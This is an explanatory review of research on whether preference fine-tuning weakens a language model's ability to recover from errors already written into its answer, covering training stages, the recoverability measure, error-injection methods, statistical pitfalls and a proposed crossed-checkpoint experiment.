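# Does preference fine-tuning reduce a language model's ability to recover from its own mistakes?

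## Training stages and what it means to recover from a mistake

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a large body of text, then put it through further stages that make it usable as an assistant. In one of these stages, preference fine-tuning, the model learns from judgments by people or another AI model that one answer is better than another. This stage gives chatbots much of their tone and helpfulness. It may also make the model worse at recovering from its own mistakes, so that it less often identifies a wrong line in its answer and still reaches the right result. Testing this takes care because a chatbot goes through several stages of training, and because people use "recovery" for several different behaviors.

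### Why a mistake stays in the text

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book (2026), a textbook on these later stages of training, gives the standard formula for the probability of a text, which multiplies together the probability of each token given all the tokens before it. To generate text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. All later probabilities depend on that token, and ordinary generation has no way to remove it.

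Suppose a model is asked "What is 17 × 6 + 8?" and begins with "17 × 6 = 112." The product should be 102, and the final answer should be 110. The incorrect 112 is now in the prefix, which is what researchers call the part of an answer that already exists, and the model can correct the error only by writing more. If it continues with "112 + 8 = 120", the addition is correct but the final answer is wrong. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how a model may either recover by reflecting on what it wrote or build further on a plausible but false premise.

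An error in the prefix can also make new errors more likely, beyond passing on a wrong number. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with integers and asked them, turn after turn, to add the value of a named word to a running total. They then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. They scored only whether the latest addition was right, so inheriting a wrong total did not count against a model. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of errors in the history rose, even for larger models. These models answered without written reasoning. Models that reasoned at length before each answer were unaffected by earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suspect that next-token prediction itself is the cause, since a model that learns to match the text so far will continue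 an error-ridden text with more errors. If they are right, part of the problem arises before preference fine-tuning.

### The stages of training

A base model has been trained only to predict text. In an example from The RLHF Book, Llama 3.1 405B Base completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with "George W. Bush", then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and what looks like web page metadata. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later training stages, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

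Lambert divides post-training, which is all the training that comes after the base model, into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, token by token. Preference fine-tuning works on whole answers, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how RLHF works. Developers sample pairs of answers from the SFT model, and people mark the better answer in each pair. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices as a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model. The paper also introduces its own method, DPO, which drops the reward model and trains directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more likely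 relative to the rejected one.

The third method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards the model when its final answer is correct. A program checks the answer, so the method doesn't rely on opinions about quality. The model often makes several attempts at the same question. In the arithmetic example, the model earns the reward if it writes "102 + 8 = 110" straight away, and also if it first writes 112 and then corrects it to 110. Developers use RLVR mainly to produce reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Post-trained models that answer without such working are called chat models.

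A post-trained model is therefore not necessarily preference-tuned, though people often treat the two terms as the same. The mix of training stages has changed a great deal over time. According to the RLHF Book, OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022 with SFT on about 10,000 examples followed by RLHF. Tülu 3 used about a million examples for SFT, about a million preference pairs, and a small RLVR run on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1 went through a short round of SFT, a large RLVR stage, and another round of SFT on about 800,000 samples. Its last stage mixed checkable rewards with preference reward models, so R1 is a reasoning model that has also had preference training.

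The clearest illustration is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released in *Olmo 3* with the checkpoints from every stage. From one base model, they made Olmo 3 Think using SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. They used the same three methods to make Olmo 3 Instruct, a chat model. They made Olmo 3 RL-Zero by applying RLVR directly to the base model, so its post-training was done without preference pairs.

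If Olmo 3 Instruct recovers from errors less often than Olmo 3 Base, DPO may not be the cause, because the base model goes through two rounds of SFT on quite different data before DPO begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that, in the 7-billion-parameter versions, the SFT for Instruct starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and then uses about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces. Comparing the checkpoints just before and just after DPO would isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning. Even the base model has had some exposure to instruction data and thinking traces, which Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included in the last part of its text-prediction training.

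### Recoverability

Xiong and colleagues define recoverability, written V(q,p), as the probability that a given model, continuing from question q and prefix p, ends with a correct final answer. To estimate V, one samples many continuations from the same prefix and computes the fraction that end correctly. If 30 of 100 continuations from "17 × 6 = 112." end in the correct answer, 110, V is about 0.30. With an empty prefix, V is the model's accuracy on the question.

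V usually changes along an answer. Xiong and colleagues followed one solution by Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, and saw the estimate of V fall from 0.891 to 0.188, with temporary rises and no single drop clearly larger than the sampling noise. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) reports a more abrupt decline in failed competition-mathematics answers by the smaller Qwen3-4B, also in its reasoning mode. Continuations from early prefixes often succeeded, but further into the answer the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low.

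Other work uses "recoverable" more loosely. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) calls a failed answer recoverable if at least one continuation from the last valid step reaches the right result. This standard is lenient, since a prefix with V of only 0.05 would meet it more than half the time if one drew 16 continuations. The larger difference is that the prefix ends before the mistake, which in the arithmetic example means before "17 × 6 = 112." A success from there shows that the model could have avoided the mistake, but not what it does once 112 is in the text.

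### Detecting, correcting, backtracking and revising

Here are five ways in which the arithmetic answer might go on.

| Text after "17 × 6 = 112." | Detects the error | Corrects it | Recovers (ends with 110) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 + 8 = 120. | no | no | no |
| 112 looks too large. Adding 8 gives 120. | yes | no | no |
| Wait, 17 × 6 is 102. So 102 + 8 = 112. | yes | yes | no |
| Wait, 17 × 6 is 102. So 102 + 8 = 110. | yes | yes | yes |
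| 112 + 8 = 110. | no | no | yes |

Cases like the last row occur in practice. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery for AI agents, found that in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, 40 of 84 successful continuations left the original error in place. Cases like the third row occur too. In a different environment of the same benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B was given a repair plan and corrected 26% of the errors, but completed no recoveries. V counts only where an answer ends, so interpreting it also requires a record of whether the model fixed the error.

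In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) define backtracking as abandoning a failing approach, and distinguish it from verification, the systematic checking of results. The instructions for sorting reasoning steps in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) give a usable rule for telling them apart. The check alone is verification, and the change of course after a failed check is backtracking. For example, "112 divided by 6 is about 18.7, so something is off" is verification, and "Start again and split 17 into 10 and 7: 60 + 42 = 102" is backtracking. A model can also backtrack from an approach that was working, so a high rate of backtracking doesn't prove that the model is skilled.

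Revision is the broadest and least informative term, because it covers any change of answer. Going from 120 to 110 is a revision, and so is going from 120 to 118 or from 110 to 120. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how eight reasoning models re-examined answers they had already stated on five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of the re-examinations left the answer unchanged, and the share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly under 2%, so a long passage of visible second-guessing may contain no correction.

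### Why a benchmark score cannot settle the question

Suppose that a model slips in a share s of its answers, and that after a slip it still reaches the right result in a share r of cases. Assume too that an answer without a slip is right. Then

accuracy = (1 − s) + s·r

where 1 − s counts the clean answers and s·r the answers that went wrong and came back. In terms of recoverability, r is the average of V(q,p) over the prefixes that end in one of the model's own slips.

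Suppose that before some stage of training, a model slips in a fraction s = 0.20 of its answers and recovers in a fraction r = 0.30 of those. Of 1,000 answers, 800 are clean and 60 of the other 200 recover, for an accuracy of 0.86. If training lowers both s and r to 0.10, 900 answers are clean and 10 of the other 100 recover, for an accuracy of 0.91. Accuracy has risen by five points while the recovery rate has fallen by two thirds. Even if the trained model never recovered, its accuracy would be 0.90, still higher than before training. A model with s = 0.20 and r = 0.55 would also score 0.91, although it slips twice as often as the trained model and recovers from a much larger share of its slips.

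Even a measured fall in r may not mean that the model has become worse at recovering from mistakes. Suppose half of the original slips were easy to repair, with a recovery rate of 0.50, and half were hard, with a rate of 0.10, for an average of 0.30. If training eliminates only the easy slips, the model is left with s = 0.10 and r = 0.10, the same figures as above, but it has lost no ability. To rule this out, an experimenter has to give both models the same faulty prefixes. Every answer then contains an error, so s is 1 and accuracy equals r.

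Published results are compatible with training that acts mostly on s. Kang and colleagues compared two reasoning models before and after an RLVR stage. Accuracy of the first stated answer rose by 4.6 points in the larger model and 7.7 in the smaller, while the contribution of everything after that answer grew by 0.3 and 0.1. This probably understates recovery, because a model that fixes 112 in its working before stating an answer is counted as correct on the first try. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) tested preference training by applying a variant of DPO to several models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the self-correction rate fell and reasoning performance rose. In DeepSeekMath-7B-SFT, which had previously had only SFT, the rate rose from 8.1 to 14.2, and to 19.1 with a second version of the method. A DPO-type method can therefore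 move the rate either way, and a lower rate may just reflect more selective revision, which is the paper's interpretation.

A few evaluations already report error rates and recovery rates separately. *GTAGym* (2026), which tests agents on tasks in a big-budget video game, reports how often agents make a first error and how often they recover from it within the next ten decisions. Agents recovered from 179 of 565 first errors (31.7%), with inconclusive cases counted as failures.

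People often leave r out when they analyze long tasks. Sinha and colleagues do so in an illustrative calculation based on an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If each step succeeds with probability p and no error is ever repaired, all t steps succeed with probability p to the power t. At p = 0.99, a 50-step task succeeds about 60% of the time. With r = 0.5, the figure is about 80%. Sinha and colleagues say that real models may correct themselves, so the 60% figure depends on an assumption about recovery that needs testing.

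### Four hypotheses

Preference training may suppress recovery by making a model less likely to write corrections that the base model could produce. This explanation requires that base models can recover from mistakes, and *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, suggests that they can. An OLMo-2 base model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens, corrected errors deliberately inserted into chains of reasoning on six tasks. If preference training suppresses recovery, V on the same faulty prefixes should be lower after the preference stage than before it.

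Alternatively, preference training may fail to teach recovery. V would then stay roughly flat across the preference stage, and a chat model's training examples would explain why it recovers poorly. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) counted words that often open a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in several SFT datasets for models without long reasoning, and found that the median example contained none.

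The model might also still have the ability to correct itself but lack a trigger for using it. Tsui shows a model that fails to correct "The answer is 3" when it is the model's own reply to 1 + 1, yet corrects the same statement when the user makes it. Across 14 chat models, adding the word "Wait" after the model's own error closed most of the gap between correcting its own errors and correcting the user's. If a trigger is missing, adding a neutral cue to the prefix should raise V sharply with no change to the model's weights. Preference training could still be responsible, because a stage that made models less likely to write "Wait" unprompted would suppress the behavior without removing the ability. Suppression and a missing trigger can therefore both explain the same model's failures.

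Finally, later training may teach the model to recover from its mistakes, whether an earlier stage removed that ability or never taught it. RLVR is the obvious candidate because it rewards a correct final answer regardless of the steps that led to it. This possibility is compatible with any of the other three, and it predicts that V is higher at the checkpoint after RLVR than at the one before. It would also mean that a finished reasoning model could show no deficit even if preference training had caused one earlier.

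## How recovery is measured and compared across training stages

A test of recovery requires a prefix containing a mistake, which either the experimenter or the model can supply. The choice affects the result. Comparing a base model with its post-trained versions is harder, because they differ in much more than their ability to recover from mistakes.

### Injecting an error

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) used a careful version of error injection. They gave a model a mathematical word problem and asked it to think step by step. If the reasoning and the answer were both right, they changed one number in the reasoning, deleted everything after it, and had the same model continue. In the arithmetic example, they would change the 102 in "17 × 6 = 102" to 103 or 99 and delete the rest. They checked by hand that the answer depended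 on each changed number, so a model that continued without correcting the error would get the wrong answer. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B Chat, all post-trained models.

The GPT-4 experiments also varied where the wrong number appeared. A copying error changes a number that appears correctly in the question or earlier reasoning, such as writing "17 × 5" when the question gives 6. A calculation error changes a number the model worked out, at its first appearance, such as writing 112 instead of 102. A propagated calculation error also repeats the wrong number later in the text. GPT-4 recovered most often from copying errors and least often from propagated ones, probably because it could still copy the correct 6 from the earlier text, whereas repeating 112 made it look confirmed. A recovery rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of error was introduced.

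With injection, the experimenter knows exactly where the error is and can give the same prefix to any number of models, but the injected errors may be unlike those that models make themselves. All three models recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. A model that writes 112 by itself has picked a fairly probable token, but it would rarely pick 203.

Some experimenters inject a whole passage into a model's reasoning. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) puts an unhelpful thought at the start, lets the model continue reasoning, and compares accuracy with and without the thought. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) interrupted a model's correct reasoning with a passage that the same model had written for a different question. They tested 15 reasoning models on mathematics questions that all 15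 could solve. AM-Thinking-32B, which had the highest benchmark average, recovered 33.4% of the time, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time. However, discarding an irrelevant passage may take a different skill from catching a multiplication error.

### Restarting from the model's own error

Another way to measure recovery is to cut off a model's wrong answer partway through and let the model continue from there. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) did this with one wrong answer per question from each of five models. It cut each answer at 10% intervals, from 10% to 90% of its length, and sampled 32 continuations from each cut. The resulting curve shows how accuracy falls as the prefix includes more of the wrong answer.

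These errors are real, but cutting an answer by length doesn't show whether the prefix already contains the mistake. A success from the 10% mark may only mean that nothing had gone wrong yet. Starting from failed answers also leaves out slips the model recovered from. Suppose a model makes 100 slips, and its chance of recovery, V, is 0.9 for half of them and 0.1 for the other half. It will fail after about 5 of the first half and 45 of the second. Average V is 0.50 over all the slips but only 0.18 over those that ended in failure. To avoid this bias, someone has to find the first wrong step in successful answers as well.

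Models used to be poor at finding the first wrong step in an answer. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 step-by-step answers from Google's PaLM 2, with the first mistake, if any, marked in each. People marked the answers for four of the five tasks and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, gave the right location, or correctly reported no mistake, in 52.87% of cases. Tyen and colleagues then cut PaLM 2's answers just before the marked step, sampled a different step to replace it, and let the model finish. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with between 5% and 22% when they cut at a random step.

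The well-known finding that models can fix errors once they are shown where the errors are comes from a test of PaLM 2. However, the wrong step was removed from the prefix before the model continued, so it never had to contradict its own text.

### Estimating V by sampling

Yee and colleagues set the software to favor the most probable token at every step, so their recovery rates are averages over many problems. Estimating V(q,p) for a single prefix takes many random continuations. If V is 0.5, an estimate from 16 continuations has a standard error of 0.125, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.18. Most changes from one reasoning step to the next are too small to detect through this noise. With 16 continuations at each point, Xiong and colleagues could detect 24.0% of the changes between neighboring points for Qwen3-14B, 18.7% for gpt-oss-20b and 2.3%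 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. All three are reasoning models, tested on problems from mathematics competitions.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two success rates near μ, one needs roughly

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² μ(1 − μ) / δ²

continuations from each prefix. In the Qwen3-14B solution that they followed closely, V changed by about 0.05 per step on average. With δ = 0.05 and μ = 0.5, n is about 1,600. Any claim to have found the exact step at which an answer became unrecoverable, on the basis of 16 samples, therefore deserves suspicion unless the drop was very large. Gradual losses do become visible once they add up, as they did over that solution as a whole.

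Comparing two training stages requires fewer continuations per prefix, because only the average across prefixes matters. Suppose two checkpoints each draw 16 continuations from the same 500 faulty prefixes, taken from 500 different questions. Even if the true gap in recovery rate between the checkpoints varies across prefixes with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average gap has a standard error of only about 0.012, so a fall of 0.05 would be easy to detect. It is therefore better to use the computation for more prefixes than for more continuations of each.

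### What can distort the comparison

As the earlier example of easy and hard slips showed, a checkpoint that continues only its own errors can seem to have lost ability when its errors have merely become harder. Letting each checkpoint continue the other's errors as well would expose this. Here are invented values of V for two checkpoints:

| Who wrote the faulty prefixes | SFT checkpoint continues | Preference-tuned checkpoint continues |
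|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Preference-tuned checkpoint | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The checkpoints are equally able to recover, since they do equally well on any given set of prefixes. The score halves from 0.40 to 0.20 only because each checkpoint is tested on its own errors, which differ.

The choice of questions can also change how models compare. On mathematics questions that all 15 models could solve, Li and Goyal found that Qwen3-30B-A3B recovered 87.8% of the time and OpenThinker3-7B 85.6%. When they instead chose questions separately for each model from those it could solve, so that stronger models could get harder questions, the rates were 60.0% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 74.5% for OpenThinker3-7B.

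Base and chat models also usually get different prompts. A chat model usually gets a chat template, a set of markers separating the user's turn from the model's. A base model usually gets a few worked examples that show what kind of text should follow. Examples without corrections may discourage corrections, while examples with them demonstrate the behavior being tested. Giving the base model the chat template can also cause problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a base model that often continued the template instead of starting a solution. The template also determines whether the error appears in the user's turn or the model's, which matters because Tsui's chat models corrected the user's errors more readily than their own. Running every checkpoint in both formats and reporting both results would be safest.

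Reasoning models also differ in format because they write out long reasoning before answering. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* separated the effect of this format from the effect of the weights by giving the Olmo 3 Think checkpoints an empty reasoning block, so that they answered directly. A recovery study could do the same.

An injected error may be unlike anything the model continuing from it would normally write. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) put errors into a model's own reasoning and into reasoning from other sources. The reasoning model QwQ did worse when the reasoning was not its own, while DeepSeek R1 could restart its reasoning in both cases. Unusual text can also raise recovery. When Yee and colleagues scrambled ten characters in the text before the wrong number, all three of their models recovered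 more often, perhaps because damaged text makes a later error more probable. A chat model's tidy prose may likewise be unfamiliar to a base model, which can be checked by computing the probability each checkpoint assigns to the prefix. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) made a similar check on agents in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* The probabilities that the model from before reinforcement learning assigned to the trained model's actions largely overlapped with those it assigned to its own.

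A model may also lack the knowledge that a repair requires. If it can't multiply 17 by 6, its failure to correct an answer of 112 isn't evidence about its ability to self-correct. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* therefore kept only 131 questions on which each of its five models had given at least one right and one wrong answer in 32 attempts, though one right answer in 32 is weak evidence that a model has the knowledge it needs. Xiong and colleagues use the difference V(q) − V(q,p), which is the drop in success when the model continues from the prefix instead of starting fresh. Suppose RLVR raises V(q) from 0.50 to 0.90 and V(q,p) for a faulty prefix from 0.35 to 0.45. The trained model recovers more often, but the drop caused by the error grows from 0.15 to 0.45. A paper could therefore report an improvement if it gave only V(q,p), or a deterioration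 if it gave only the difference.

Sometimes a trigger word at the start of an answer can raise a base model's accuracy about as much as further training does. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the first two tokens of the answer for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model: a period followed by two line breaks, then "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by RLVR directly from the base model. The effect on recovery tests could be large, because every prefix includes the opening of an answer. A base model that continues a reasoning model's faulty answer is given the "Okay" along with the mistake, and may recover because of it.

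The position of the cue also matters. Wang and colleagues got 69–71% when they inserted "Okay" at the first or second paragraph, but 23–30% at the third to sixth, which was below the 38% without any cue. The opening may account for only part of the difference. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered a substantial part of the gain from reinforcement learning but left a substantial gap. The simplest control is to compare each faulty prefix with a copy in which only the error is corrected, so that both have the same opening.

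Finally, a model may reach the right answer by ignoring its written reasoning instead of correcting it. Yee and colleagues called a recovery faithful if the model explicitly identified the error, and unfaithful if it reached the right answer without doing so. They labeled the responses by hand because, in 2024, they could not get a language model to do it accurately. With larger errors, GPT-4 made more faithful recoveries and fewer unfaithful ones, while nearly all the extra recoveries in Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were unfaithful. The overall recovery rate can therefore rise even when a model explicitly identifies hardly any more errors.

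An easier check is to test the model without written working. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, gave addition problems to three successive checkpoints of Olmo 3 Instruct. Written working produced no statistically significant gain at the SFT and DPO checkpoints, but a gain of 6.2 percentage points after RLVR. A model that can add without written working can reach the right total whatever the working contains.

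All of these measurements also depend on how many turns or how much text the model is allowed. Zhu and colleagues found that the advantage of trained agents grew with the number of turns they could take, and shrank or even reversed when turns were few. Dalton found that the RLVR checkpoint sometimes never finished its answer, even with a very high length limit, and analyzed only the finished answers. Excluding unfinished answers raises such a model's score and counting them as failures lowers it, so a study should report both results.

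### The crossed checkpoint experiment

Testing whether preference fine-tuning reduces recovery requires a model family with public checkpoints from every training stage. Olmo 3 is one candidate, with Base, Instruct-SFT, Instruct-DPO and final Instruct models. Tülu 3 is another, with SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints built on Llama 3.1 8B. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) has already tracked confident wrong answers through all four stages of the Tülu line, so this kind of comparison is practical.

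1. Choose questions that all four checkpoints can solve fairly often with written working but seldom without it.
2. Sample answers from each checkpoint, find the first wrong step in each faulty one, including those that ended correctly, and cut just after that step. Keep 500 such prefixes per checkpoint.
3. Make a twin of every prefix in which the wrong step is right and everything else is the same.
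4. Have every checkpoint continue every prefix and every twin 16 times, in the same prompt format and with the same token limit.
5. Score the final answers, and label whether the text identifies the error.

This comes to 128,000 continuations from faulty prefixes and another 128,000 from the twins. The results form a table like the invented one above, with four rows and four columns. Each row uses the same errors, so differences along it show how well the checkpoints recover from them. If preference tuning suppresses recovery, V should fall from the SFT column to the DPO column in every row, while V on the twins should stay about the same. If V falls on the twins too, the model has probably become worse at the problems in general. Repeating the test with "Wait" after the error would then show whether a cue restores the lost ability.

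A further comparison could test whether RLVR removes the effects of preference tuning. Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 twice, once from the SFT checkpoint and once from the DPO checkpoint. The run from the DPO checkpoint gave consistently better benchmark results. If the two resulting models differed in V on the same faulty prefixes, preference tuning would have had an effect that RLVR did not remove.

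For Olmo 3, the experiment should also include the Think model's SFT checkpoint, because SFT for Instruct starts from it. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports a self-correction prevalence of 34.5% in Think-SFT's answers and 1.0% in Instruct-SFT's. Most of the visible self-correction therefore disappeared during supervised fine-tuning, before preference fine-tuning began. But these figures only measure how often self-correction appears, and V could have fallen by much less.

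### Studies that cover part of the experiment

A search of preprints up to early December 2026 found no study that runs this experiment in full. The closest mostly concern reinforcement learning. Li and Goyal took two small models that had been through SFT on reasoning from AM-Thinking-32B and had stopped improving, then trained them further with rewards for correct answers. Recovery from misleading passages rose by 15.3 to 28.9 percentage points, while benchmark scores rose by only 5.4 to 7.6. The comparison isolates a single training stage well, but it did not include preference tuning.

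Zhu and colleagues used a method closer to the one needed here. They compared Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, starting both versions from the same situations. (They call the earlier version the base model, meaning only that it had not yet had this training.) In ordinary situations, the trained model chose the better next action in 42.8% of cases on FrozenLake, a grid navigation game, and 46.8% on a coding task. After an injected wrong action, those figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%, respectively. The trained model also succeeded more often than the earlier version from the same error states, by 51.3% to 38.6% on FrozenLake and 38.5% to 22.9% on coding. Since the trained model had no advantage in ordinary situations, this is good evidence that the training improved recovery in particular.

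By contrast, *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B reduced the number of errors agents made but left their recovery rates largely unchanged. These rates appear to be measured on errors from each model's own runs. If training removed the errors that were easier to recover from, an unchanged rate on the harder ones could hide a real improvement. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by using shared error states, so their result is better evidence of a model's ability to recover.

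*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) injected arithmetic errors into correctly solved problems at 13 checkpoints of a small OLMo 2 model during RLVR. It tested how the model's internal states encode these errors but did not measure whether the model recovered from them, although the setup provided much of what that would require.

Only Dalton has checkpoints from before and after a preference stage answer from each other's working. The SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of Olmo 3 Instruct each wrote out their working for addition problems, then each gave final answers based on the others' working. All three reached similar accuracy when given working from the same source, and all three were more accurate with working from the RLVR checkpoint. The checkpoints therefore differed in how useful their working was, with little sign that DPO had made the model worse at using what it read.

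In a separate test on the same checkpoints, Dalton blocked the model's access to particular lines of its working. Hiding a line about a carried digit changed the later predictions of the DPO and RLVR checkpoints more than those of the SFT checkpoint. A model that relies more on its written steps might also be more exposed to a wrong one, but Dalton put no errors into the working in the crossed test. That test also included no base model, and the models that received the working had to answer immediately, so a checkpoint that would have written "Wait" and fixed a mistake had no chance to do so.

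## Error correction in base models before any fine-tuning

Preference fine-tuning can only reduce recovery if base models can recover. In the most direct test, Essential AI found that they can, but its main results come from prompts that end with the word "Wait". In theory, base models should be bad at recovery, because a model that predicts text well should expect more errors after the first one.

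### Why a text predictor might continue an error

A base model learns to predict text, and an error in a text is evidence about who wrote the text. Suppose that 90% of the worked solutions in the training data come from careful writers, who get 1% of their steps wrong, and 10% come from careless writers, who get 20% wrong. At the start of a solution, the chance that a step is wrong is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 2.9%. After one wrong step, the chance that the writer is careless rises from 10% to 0.020/0.029, or about 69%, and the chance that the next step is also wrong rises to about 14%. A model that had learned these statistics perfectly would be nearly five times as likely to get a step wrong after a first error as at the start, even if it could do the arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues suspected essentially this explanation for the results of their running-total experiment.

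Researchers first studied the pattern in chat models. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false claim. When asked about the false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models could therefore reject many of these claims, but still made them in support of an answer they had already given. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that wrong text earlier in the prompt strengthens the model's learned association with a wrong continuation.

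Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how an unsupported claim affects the next claim in long factual answers by Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Chakrabarti concludes that errors snowball faster in bigger models. However, the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 0.74 in the smallest model to 0.29 in the larger one. Multiplying by those factors gives a chance after an unsupported claim of about 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.50 in the larger one. The larger model was therefore less likely to make an unsupported claim in both situations, but its advantage was smaller after an error.

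ChatGPT and GPT-4 had been post-trained, and the names of Chakrabarti's Qwen3 models match those of the post-trained releases, so these results can't show whether text prediction or later training causes snowballing.

The theoretical argument also leaves out that real writers sometimes go back and fix a step, which the writers in the example above never do. A good text predictor should then produce corrections about as often as they appear in similar text. Such corrections are probably rare, because people usually remove their mistakes before publishing. But when "Wait," follows a calculation, an objection is quite likely to come next. The argument therefore predicts that a base model will seldom correct an error without a cue, and will do so much more often with one.

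### How Essential AI built its test

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* used 40 checkpoints of the OLMo-2 base models, all saved during the first stage of text-prediction training. The models have 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and the checkpoints had been trained on between 38 billion and about 6 trillion tokens.

The researchers tested two kinds of error. For supplied errors, they gave every checkpoint the same faulty reasoning, which they based on six existing question sets and produced with the help of other models.

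| Questions | How the researchers made the faulty reasoning | Items |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | DeepSeek-V3 turned a correct solution into a program, put an error in it, and turned it back into prose | 9,070 |
| GSM8K-Platinum (a cleaned-up GSM8K) | Same method | 8,223 |
| CruxEval, predicting a function's input | GPT-4o wrote reasoning that led to an answer known to fail | 605 |
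| CruxEval, predicting a function's output | Same method | 704 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning puzzles) | DeepSeek-V3's own wrong answers, or wrong reasoning that it wrote on request | 6,511 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | A similar passage without the answer, followed by the answer to another question | 2,961 |

The researchers altered the mathematics problems in seven ways. One changed a starting value. The other six changed a calculation, added a needless step or left out a necessary one, either in the middle of the solution or at the end. The researchers discarded any item in which the final answer stayed the same. In TriviaQA, the model has to disregard an unhelpful passage rather than repair a faulty chain of reasoning.

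In one item, a man buys a $400 radiator at 80% off and pays a mechanic $50 an hour for three hours. The prompt includes reasoning with the correct costs of $80 for the radiator and $150 for the mechanic, but an incorrect total of $80, and it ends with "Wait,". A 7-billion-parameter checkpoint trained on only 353 billion tokens wrote that 80 was not the answer and that it had left out the mechanic, then gave the correct total of $230.

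To test correction of the models' own errors, the researchers ran each checkpoint on the original questions and used its wrong answers as the prefix, again followed by "Wait,". They kept only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had answered incorrectly. In both tests, the faulty text follows the question, with no chat template to mark who wrote it. The source of the error therefore changes between the tests while its position stays the same, whereas Tsui's comparison of chat models moved the same error from the user's message to the model's reply.

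### How much the base models recovered

Six datasets and 40 checkpoints give 240 combinations. In 231 of them, the model reached a correct answer after at least one supplied error, and in 154 it did so after at least one of its own errors. This is a very low bar, since a checkpoint could meet it on GSM8K by solving one of 9,070 items, or about 0.01%. The paper also states that models showed some ability to correct themselves in about 64.2% of "task attempts", but that figure is 154 divided by 240, the share of combinations with at least one success. The success rate on individual attempts could be far lower.

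The paper shows its success rates only in graphs. Its tables report how many checkpoints had any success and how strongly the results correlated with the logarithm of training compute.

| Dataset | Checkpoints with any success: supplied / own errors | Accuracy and log compute: supplied / own errors | Explicitly identifying an error and log compute: own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40 / 35 | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.88 |
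| CruxEval, input | 31 / 21 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CruxEval, output | 40 / 22 | 0.72 / 0.38 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K | 40 / 28 | 0.84 / 0.26 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 40 / 26 | 0.84 / 0.32 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 40 / 22 | 0.72 / 0.09 | 0.73 |

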